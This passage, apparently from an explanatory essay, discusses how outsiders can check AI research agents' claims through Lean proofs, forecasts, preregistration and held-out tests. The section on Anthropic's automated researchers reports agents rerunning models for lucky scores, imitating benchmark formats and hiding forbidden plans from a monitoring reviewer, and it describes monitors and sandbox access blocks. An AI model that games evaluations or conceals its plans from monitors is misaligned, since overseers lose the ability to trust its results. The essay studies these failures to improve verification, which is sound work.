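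Twenty independent trials therefore have at most a 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) chance of missing a wrong answer. A claim that started with a 20% chance of being true would have odds of at least 262,144 to 1 in its favor after passing all twenty. For the large matrices, the trials take about 2 billion operations instead of 137 billion.

The checker must toss the coins after the answer is fixed, because an agent that knew the checker would use (1, 0) could put anything in the second column. Computers round numbers, so real checks have to allow small differences, and errors smaller than the allowance get through. A pass covers only the matrices tested, so it can't show that a program will multiply the next pair correctly.

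### What a computer-checked proof settles

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no single example can confirm them. But a proof can, if a machine can check every step. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, because a mistake in it can make it fail but can't get a false statement accepted.

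*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim as its author words it from the formal statement that the computer checks. Lean establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that it matches the announced claim. If an AI system is supposed to prove that there are infinitely many odd numbers and instead proves that there are infinitely many primes, Lean will accept the proof, because that statement is also true.

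Definitions can hide the same problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which n is defined as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's library defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so a formal version can treat n as 0 and prove things about it. A reader who sees only that Lean accepted the theorem can't tell that it concerns a number that doesn't exist.

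An outsider, or someone hired to help, therefore has to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses. They should also have Lean list the axioms behind the theorem, which reveals any extra assumptions and any use of "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing proof. They don't have to read the proof itself, which saves a lot of work when the proof is long, as with Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

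Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Setting x = 0 shows the mistake, since the original expression gives 1 and the factored version gives −1. ChatGPT used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the correction, and returned a valid Lean proof. Lean's acceptance was therefore no evidence for the written argument.

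Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves less. Another estimate differs in both its formula and its method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they matter a good deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with four derivatives, because the Lean code checks only a weaker version.

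A mismatch between the formal statements and the original claims is worse for an outsider. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but a Lean user who went through them could not find an accurate one. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Eigner and colleagues warn that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree.

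Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, even one that could solve the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't prevent a careful reader from comparing one short statement with one announcement.

### Arguments that prove too much

Many results come without a formal proof. OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-generated mathematics contained 719 manuscripts after the company withdrew three, and only about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. For the rest, an outsider can check whether the argument would also prove something known to be false.

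Suppose someone offers a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the proof never uses the fact that the number is even. It would then also prove that 11 is the sum of two primes. Because 11 is odd, one of those primes would have to be 2, and the other would be 9, which is not prime. The proof must therefore contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.

An outsider can check whether an argument would also prove something known to be false. *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (Aaronson, 2008) gives the example of a proof that the problem 3SAT takes exponential time, when the same reasoning would apply to 2SAT. Both problems ask whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold in 3SAT, and at least one of two in 2SAT. Computer scientists know a fast method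 for 2SAT, so any argument implying that 2SAT takes exponential time is wrong.

Researchers publicly applied this check in August 2010, after Vinay Deolalikar circulated a claimed proof that P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP means that for some problems, no fast method can find a solution even though anyone can check one quickly. Deolalikar argued that the set of solutions to a large problem of the SAT type can be too complicated for any fast method to describe. Within days, other researchers asked why the argument didn't also apply to easier problems, as Lipton recounts in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof* (2010). One was XORSAT, which a computer can solve quickly because its conditions amount to simple linear equations.

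*The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old* (2010) explains how Ryan Williams made the objection sharper. Any SAT problem that has a solution can be changed by swapping "true" and "false" throughout for each variable that the solution makes true. The solutions keep the same pattern of distances and clusters, but setting every variable to false now solves the problem. If an argument relied only on that pattern to show that the original problem is hard, it would also imply that the new problem is hard, even though the new one is easy to solve.

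Deolalikar replied that XORSAT did not threaten his proof because its equations give its solutions a simple description. Critics called this circular because it exempted XORSAT on the grounds that people already knew the problem was easy. In the comments on the same post, Tao compared the proof to a blueprint for a car that, according to the plans, would run just as well on tap water. The inventor's reply seemed to be that everyone knows cars can't run on water. A good reply would have named the step in the proof that fails for XORSAT. *Deolalikar's claim one year later* (2011) reported "no compelling sign of a proof".

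An outsider can ask a research agent for the false statement closest to its claim, and for the exact step where its argument would fail if used to prove that statement. Judging the answer may take a specialist, but it is a bad sign if the agent doesn't identify a step. Failing this check is stronger evidence against the argument than against its conclusion. Most computer scientists, for example, still believed that P ≠ NP after rejecting Deolalikar's proof. Passing is only weak evidence that the argument is correct, because an argument can contain a mistake without proving anything absurd. Aaronson warns that a paper can pass all ten of his tests and still be wrong.

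### Why the pipes have no witness

None of these methods can confirm the water company's main claim, because the formula's success depends on pipes underground and weather that hasn't happened yet. A factor or a polynomial map, by contrast, can be written down in full, and anyone can calculate with it. If the agent supplies the old burst records, the manager can recalculate how the formula would have done last winter, but that confirms only a calculation about the past. Eigner and colleagues likewise say their tools can't cover empirical claims that need testing against data.

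Unlike most claims about the world, the one about the elliptic-curve seeds could be tested by direct calculation. A simple rule produced the seeds exactly, they were long enough to rule out coincidence, and NIST had published every digit. Records of pipe bursts have none of these advantages. They depend on soil, traffic, frost and how people filled in the forms, so a correct formula would match them only roughly, and a wrong one might too. Some empirical claims can be checked by inspecting an object, such as a leaking joint under a particular street. Digging there could confirm the leak, but it would reveal little about the other pipes in the network.

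## What does a prediction made in advance add?

Suppose the agent's formula for the water company fits the last ten winters very well. This is unsurprising, because the agent built the formula from the records of those winters. If the manager lodges the list of pipes with a notary in October, and 60% of the coming winter's bursts are in pipes on that list, most people would find this much more convincing than the fit to past winters. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether it should be more convincing.

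A theory accommodates a fact if its author already had the fact and made the theory fit it. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who held that a theory can't predict a surprising result correctly by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not sway scientists. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. In his view, that reason provides the extra support, so a mere guess gains none from being made before the data were seen.

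### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends predictivism with a thought experiment. A copyist watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, writes down the results and adds a guess that the 100th toss will be heads. A forecaster writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Their lists are identical, and both match the first 99 tosses. Yet the people Maher asked thought the copyist had about a 50% chance of being right about the 100th toss, while the forecaster's chance was close to 100%.

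Like the eclipse predictor in Goldman's example, the forecaster probably has a method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if the odds that someone can reliably predict coin tosses start at one in a trillion, 99 correct predictions raise them to about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favor. The copyist would get the same 99 results right with or without a method, so those results don't change the odds that the copyist has one.

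Maher accepts that prediction adds nothing if people already know how reliable the method is. But outsiders seldom know how reliable a research agent is on a new kind of problem.

Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 used gaps in the periodic table to describe three undiscovered elements. Chemists were sceptical until one of the three, gallium, was found. After the discovery of scandium they expected the last one too, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal four years before anyone found it. Maher argues that because the table had contained 62 elements from the start, two more could hardly have changed so many minds unless chemists gave predictions extra weight. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, find the history less clear, because the table also made sense of much known chemistry, and it is hard to tell whether that or the predictions impressed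 chemists more.

The philosopher Marc Lange objects that the coin example only works because the tosses look random. If all 99 had alternated between tails and heads, most people would trust the copyist's next entry about as much as the forecaster's. Lange thinks our trust should depend on whether the parts of a theory belong together, so that success in one part is a reason to expect success in the others. This is a good objection for someone who can see the pattern, but the manager can't tell whether the formula's weights for age, acidity and temperature swings belong together or whether the agent assembled them to match ten particular winters. To the manager, the formula is like the random-looking list, so a correct forecast is still informative.

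### Facts that went into the theory

John Worrall's *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that Maher's account, properly analysed, gives no scientific significance to whether a theory or the evidence for it came first. In Worrall's view, even an old fact can fully support a theory, as long as nobody needed that fact to construct the theory.

For example, astronomers had known since antiquity that planets sometimes appear to move backwards. This follows naturally from Copernicus's idea that the Earth and the other planets orbit the sun, because the Earth periodically passes other planets. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add extra circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to match the observations. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's basic idea, but by itself it doesn't support the idea of a central Earth.

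Facts used to build a theory can still help set its details. Physicists can shine sodium light through two slits and calculate its wavelength from the pattern of light and dark bands. The bands support that wavelength only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. If the physicists then use the wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, the result supports the wave theory itself. Similarly, the agent can use ten winters of records to estimate how much weight to give soil acidity, provided that acidity matters at all.

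Early versions of this view depended on which facts the theorist had used. Critics replied that a theorist's knowledge and intentions have no bearing on whether a theory is true. Worrall instead asks which facts the theory needed, whatever its author had in mind, but an outsider would have to follow the theory's construction to find out. Douglas and Magnus point out that establishing whether a prediction came before the evidence is fairly easy, while establishing whether a scientist used evidence that was already available is harder. The prediction's date is therefore a convenient substitute, because however the agent reasoned, it can't have used bursts that hadn't happened yet.

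### Formulas that fit too well

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue that prediction is valuable because it guards against fitting data too closely. All measurements reflect accidents as well as patterns. For example, a lorry might crack a water main one January. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can match that break by treating the soil on that street as dangerous, but it will then predict new winters less accurately than a simpler formula would.

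Statisticians have ways to guard against overfitting without waiting for new data. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike criterion, which estimates how well a type of formula will predict:

score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

When the score uses natural logarithms, a formula with 40 adjustable numbers scores better than one with 3 only if it makes the data about 10¹⁶ times as probable.

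In their main example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before proposing a theory. If they arrive at the same theory, or if someone can calculate and compare their theories' scores, Penny's prediction adds nothing. But an outsider usually doesn't know what the theories are or how Penny and Annie reached them, and in that case Penny's success is a reason to think her theory is not overfitted.

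Accommodation can also be harmless. In another of their examples, someone measures a desk at about 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide, and nobody would ask for a prediction first. Douglas and Magnus object that such cases concern only the step from data to a pattern, such as the width of a desk or the true curve behind scattered points, and that finding a theory to explain the pattern is a further step. The objection limits the argument in science generally, but it matters less to the manager, who mainly needs to know where pipes will burst.

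Most of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether prediction has value in itself. Few deny that a correct prediction can be a sign of other strengths, such as a reliable method or a formula that isn't overfitted. A specialist may be able to check for those strengths directly, but an outsider has to rely on the prediction.

Prediction has one disadvantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that researchers are more likely to have manipulated or fabricated data that a theory predicted than data that the theory was built to fit. Someone who has announced a forecast has a motive to make it come true. The company can deal with this by not telling the crews who record next winter's bursts which pipes are on the list.

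### How narrow was the forecast?

A forecast that some old pipes will burst next winter is almost certain to come true, so its success is no evidence for any theory. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought much of psychology tested its theories in nearly this way. Meehl (1990) contrasts strong theories, which predict a particular number, with weak ones, which predict only that one group will score higher than another or that two things are related. More data makes the test harder for a strong theory, because it exposes even small errors, but easier for a weak one. Almost any two groups differ slightly, so a large enough sample will reveal a difference, and a false theory will predict its direction correctly about half the time.

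The likelihood ratio shows how much narrowness is worth. Suppose that a forecast from a true theory succeeds 90% of the time, and that if the theory is false, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere in the plausible range. A forecast that covers 5% of the range then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. One that covers half the range has a ratio of 1.8. For a claim that starts with a 20% chance of being true, the results are as follows:

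| Share of the range covered | Likelihood ratio of a success | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 82% | 3% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 53% | 3% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% | 5% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Chance affects the result even when the theory is true, so a forecast can't be arbitrarily narrow. A random tenth of the pipes would catch about 10% of the bursts, so the plausible range for the agent's list might run from 10% to 100%. If there are 100 bursts next winter and they happen independently, a formula with a true catch rate of 60% will score between 52% and 68% about nine times in ten. That window covers 18% of the range, so the likelihood ratio is about 5 (90% divided by 18%). With 1,300 bursts, the window shrinks to roughly 58% to 62%, and the ratio rises to 18.

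The plausible range also depends on what other theories predict. If a list of the oldest tenth of the pipes would catch 55% of the bursts, the agent's 60% is little evidence about the effect of soil or temperature. The manager can check by giving both lists to the notary and later comparing how many bursts each one caught.

### Fewer successes once researchers fix their plans

If researchers can choose what to report after seeing the data, more of their studies should appear to succeed. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The later teams had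 all entered their trials in a public registry before publishing, which none of the earlier teams had done, and they had to name their main outcome in advance.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If they could have picked the main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have counted as successes, which is not far from the earlier rate.

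Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall. Placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, and industry involvement would have pushed results in the positive direction. But ordinary care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute was more directly involved in running the later trials. Many other things may have changed around 2000, so they don't conclude that registration caused the fall.

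Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found an equally large gap in psychology. Results for the first hypothesis were positive in 96% of 152 ordinary articles and 44% of 71 Registered Reports. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal accepts a Registered Report based on its plan, before anyone collects data, and promises to publish it whatever the results.

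This format stops journals that prefer positive results from leaving failures unpublished, and it stops researchers from adjusting their main analysis until it succeeds. Scheel and colleagues suggest that one or both of these effects may explain the gap. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they already doubt, which would produce more failures even if nothing else changed. Posting a plan without a journal's promise to publish the results may have much less effect. In 193 psychology studies with such plans, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without them.

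Parapsychology is a useful case because most scientists think there is nothing for it to find. *Registered reports* analyzes early examples from that field, which tested extrasensory perception and influencing objects by thought. In ordinary papers, 28.4% of 232 tests were significant, compared with 8.4% of 131 tests in Registered Reports. If the effects don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, and 8.4% is within the margin of error of that. Both percentages would then be the rates at which false claims pass. If 90% of true claims would pass in either format, a true claim is about 3 times as likely to pass as a false one in an ordinary paper, and about 11 times as likely in a Registered Report.

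### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI agents can try hundreds of ideas in the time a person takes to test one, so they have many more chances to pick a lucky result. An Anthropic study from August 2026 included several safeguards against this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher. Its task was to find training methods that would make smaller AI models behave better. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour:

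| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
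| Hallucination | Makes claims that the given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five automated research agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each experiment, the agent wrote a short paper that described its method, training data and settings but included no results. The system froze the paper under a permanent identifier and later published it unchanged beside the score. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions. Another rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper. The agent then trained the smaller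 model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored it.

The evaluator measured what fraction of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each benchmark, or standard test. For example, a model that went from 60% to 80% had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if any one of them shows no improvement. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark. The agents' instructions never mentioned it, and the operating system blocked their access to its data.

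For all ten failures, the method with the best overall score also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a new test for the ones they chose. They used Petri, an automated audit that tests models in simulated conversations, and the chosen methods beat the original models in almost every comparison. The gains on the held-out benchmarks also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

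Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, so luck probably helped. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model it trained scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

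The frozen papers prevent an agent from changing its account of a method after seeing the score, but they don't forecast the score. A method that closed 5% of the gap would fit its paper as well as one that closed 50%. An agent could freeze 150 papers, run all the experiments and point to the best result without contradicting any of them. To make a forecast, it would have to add a statement such as "this method will close 25% to 35% of the gap". If every paper included such a forecast, outsiders could see how often the agents were right, the kind of record Maher's argument relies on. Chen and colleagues suggest a related idea for future work, training a system to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it.

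Monitors also reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods afterwards and flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a better score by chance. In 10, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it had tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues did not report any flagged method as a winner. The true number may be higher because the monitors may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

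To guard against side effects, the study's evaluator also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's score in mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. A drop counted as significant if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model lay entirely below the interval for the original. A method can pass this rule despite a large drop if the test is short. Suppose a test has 300 questions and the original model gets 60% right, with an interval from 54.5% to 65.5%. A trained model that gets 49% right has an interval from 43.3% to 54.7%. The intervals just overlap, so the method passes despite a drop of 11 points. A stricter rule would require the agent to show that any drop was smaller than, say, 3 points, which is harder to show with a short test.

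Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a web version of the study, says at one point that the reported methods preserve general capability. The paper says they "largely" preserve it, which is closer to what this rule can establish.

### Did the agent already know the result?

Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts a theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts the same evidence. A timestamp on that prediction would be genuine but would show only when the scientist wrote it down. Douglas and Magnus think such deception is rare, but an agent that can finish an experiment in half an hour could do much the same without meaning to deceive anyone, by trying out its ideas before writing a plan.

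Suppose that 5% of false claims would pass a test, and that an agent privately tries 20 false ideas on it and registers one that passed. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the public test uses the same data, the agent already knows the result, and the likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 18 to less than 2. New data would solve most of this problem, because a false idea that passed by chance would seldom pass again. It would not help if the idea passed because of a flaw in the experiment, such as an error in the scoring code, because the same flaw would probably produce another pass.

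An agent could also register many forecasts and show only the one that came true. If 20 forecasts each cover a different 5% of the range of possible results, one of them is bound to be right. The manager should ask how many forecasts the agent has registered, and where.

A run log, which automatically records every experiment, lets an outsider count the attempts that came before a forecast without understanding them. The log must be stored where the agent can't edit it, and it won't show experiments the agent ran elsewhere. In Anthropic's study, every method had to be scored by a separate evaluator, so there was a record of how many attempts were scored.

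Protection is stronger if an outside experimenter runs the test after the agent has registered its forecast, using data the agent has never had. The agent may have run similar experiments privately, but that is ordinary preparation, because it can't see this test's result in advance. The water company doesn't need to hire an experimenter, since no agent can observe next winter ahead of time and the notary's date is therefore enough.

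### Research that starts without a hypothesis

Much good research begins with no hypothesis to register. Mendeleev's periodic table came from a search for patterns in the properties of the elements, so a rule requiring a prediction at the outset would have excluded it. Many chemists thought this kind of search was little better than guesswork. When John Newlands presented an earlier pattern in 1866, Maher recounts, someone asked whether he had tried arranging the elements alphabetically.

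Mendeleev made his predictions after searching for patterns, and those predictions set his table apart from a coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. With 200 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about ten correlations would pass even if none of the experiences mattered. Researchers can use such a search to find candidates, then predict which ones will appear again in new children. Registered Reports also allow exploration. *Practical routes to preregistration* notes that authors may add further analyses once they have the data.

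The water company's agent may have found the role of soil acidity by searching old records without a theory. That is no reason to reject its formula, because the list for next winter is still a forecast. Some claims don't need a forecast. If someone draws a large random sample of tickets from an urn and 30% are black, that is good evidence that about 30% of all the tickets are black, even though the claim came from the data.

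The main drawback of a forecast is often the delay. Pipes will burst while the manager waits to find out whether the formula works. If the company withheld some of its old records from the agent, the manager can test the formula on those today.

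## What does success on held-out data show?

The agent's formula could match ten winters of bursts without capturing anything true about pipes. In the extreme case, it could be just a list of the pipes that burst, which would fit the old records perfectly and predict nothing. Such a formula would fail on held-out data, such as one district's repair records that the company kept from the agent, because none of that district's bursts would be on the list.

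A realistic formula fails less completely. If it overfits accidents in the old records, such as the lorry that cracked a main, it scores worse in the withheld district, where those accidents didn't happen. The manager can see the lower score without understanding the formula or waiting for winter.

### What makes the test fair

A held-out test needs data that the agent has not seen, that nobody has used to choose among results, and that differ from the training data in the ways that matter to the claim.

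Data can leak by accident, for instance if the agent finds the withheld district's bursts in an old annual report. A leak is harder to notice when it happens through the agent's choice of formula. If the agent submits ten formulas and the company sends back ten scores, the agent's choice of the best formula depends on the withheld records, even though it has never seen them.

What a pass can show depends on how the company divides its records. If it withheld a random tenth of the pipes, they would lie on the same streets as the rest and have gone through the same frosts. Since the claim is about next winter, it would be better to withhold the most recent winters. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which had coding agents repeat one task many times, used a later year of data this way to measure how much scores from the tuning year overstated each gain.

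Even testing a formula on a new district and a new winter may miss a fault that comes from how the data was collected. Suppose that crews measure soil acidity only when they dig up a burst pipe. Every pipe with an acidity figure has then burst at some point, and a formula can do well by picking those pipes. It will pass in every district and every past winter, because crews filled in the forms the same way everywhere. It will be much less useful next winter, when the new bursts happen before anyone measures the soil. To expose the fault, the company needs data collected differently, such as a soil survey of all the pipes in one area.

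In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in tests of AI agents. They studied methods that rewrite an agent's instructions, notes or tools and keep whichever version scores best. Large gains had been reported for some of them. Adding one sentence to the agent's original instructions typically recovered 90% of the gain, usually because the sentence suited a quirk of the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When the researchers repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Testing on new questions would not have revealed the problem if the same grader had marked the answers.

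### The best of 150 equal methods

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Suppose that 150 methods are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and that someone scores them on the same 400 held-out items. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the truth, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 points

The highest of 150 independent scores lies on average about 2.65 standard errors above the true value. The best method will therefore appear to be about 76% accurate, six points better than it is. The size of this false gain depends on the number of methods and the number of items:

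| Methods tried | 400 items | 1,600 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 points | 1.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 150 | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 7.4 points | 3.7 points | 1.5 points |

Testing on ten times as many items shrinks the false gain by about two-thirds, while trying ten times as many methods enlarges it much less. The table's figures are for methods that make their mistakes independently. If the methods tend to get the same items wrong, their scores rise and fall together and the best one gains less from luck. With a correlation of 0.75 between methods, the false gain of six points falls to three.

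A pass on held-out data can be very weak evidence when an agent tries many methods and reports only the best. If a method must get at least 300 of the 400 items right (75%) to pass, a single method with a true accuracy of 70% passes about 1.6% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 78% passes about 93% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then about 58, enough to raise a claim's probability from 20% to 94%. But if an agent tries 150 methods and reports the best, at least one will pass about 91% of the time even when none is better than 70%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, and a pass raises the same claim's probability from 20% to only 21%.

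Testing the chosen method once on fresh data removes the false gain that came from picking the best scorer. A method with a true accuracy of 70% will then score about 70% on average, however many methods it was compared with.

Zeng and colleagues measured this effect with real agents. They generated 100 sets of written instructions and ran each one 16 times on each of ten test tasks. Keeping the best set for each task seemed to raise the success rate from 49% to 62%. They calculated that the same procedure would have given a rate only about three points lower if all 100 sets were equally good. Some of the instructions did help, but the usual selection methods could not identify them. In a separate pool of candidates, a selector that scored each one on a single run picked the better of two 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance.

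Small published gains deserve the same suspicion. In nine papers on such methods, Zeng and colleagues found 171 comparisons in which the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Only six of the results were averages over more than one run of the method. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, confirming a lead of that size would take about 23 runs of each method.

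### A held-out set that can answer many questions

Testing only once is a severe rule for an agent that tries hundreds of ideas, especially if data are scarce. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a way to use one held-out set repeatedly. Their procedure, Thresholdout, stands between the researcher and the data:

1. The researcher submits a formula and asks how accurate it is.
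2. Thresholdout calculates the accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, blurred by some random noise, it returns the training figure.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

With a threshold of about 4 points, an agent whose formula scores 78% on the training data and 77% on the held-out data would get back the training score, 78%, and learn only that the two scores roughly agree. If the formula scored 90% on the training data and 71% on the held-out data, the agent would get an answer close to 71% and have one fewer such answer left in its budget.

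This works because each answer reveals very little about any single held-out record, so the agent has little to fit its next formula to. The exact property is differential privacy, which limits how much changing one record can alter the probability of any set of answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by the same group, covers the more general use of differential privacy to keep repeated analyses valid. For Thresholdout, changing one record can multiply or divide a probability by at most

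e^(2B ÷ (σn))

where B is the budget, σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of held-out records. With a budget of 10, noise of 1 point (0.01) and 10,000 records, the factor is e^0.2, or 1.22, which is good protection. With 400 records it is e^5, or 148, which is hardly any.

A small set would also use up its budget quickly. If the training and held-out sets contain 400 records each, their scores will differ by more than 4 points by chance alone for about one formula in five, and a budget of 10 will usually run out before the agent has tested fifty formulas.

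The guarantee therefore requires a large held-out set, a limited budget and a researcher who has no other access to the data. The records must also be a random sample of the cases the claim is about. Thresholdout would score the soil formula accurately on the held-out records, but the formula would still predict poorly for the manager next winter.

The guaranteed accuracy can be modest too. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives a margin of error that holds for all the answers together, but it is never smaller than the threshold divided by the square root of the allowed chance of failure. For a threshold of 4 points and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is at least about 18 points, however many records there are. The actual errors may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. For the water company, it would be simpler to withhold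 two sets of records, let the agent use one to choose its formula, and test that formula once on the other.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents beat human researchers by a wide margin on a held-out test. Both worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable AI model when the only available teacher is a less capable one. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

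Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small language model as the teacher and one about eight times as large as the student. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher labelled the examples, with many mistakes, and the student had to learn from those labels. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

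PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the same student achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Those were the study's two main results, although the 60% and 80% are made up. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The computing cost about $18,000.

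The held-out test met only some of the requirements of a fair test. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the agents' working environment, but the agents could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set, meaning data used to choose among methods. PGR also magnifies the effect of luck. If the teacher scores 20 points below the best possible score, six points of accuracy gained by luck would add 0.3 to the PGR. Luck of that size could not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily change the ranking of the agents' leading methods.

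The researchers therefore tried two of the leading ideas on new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and computer code were correct. They let themselves adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best idea had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding. According to Wen and colleagues, it relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

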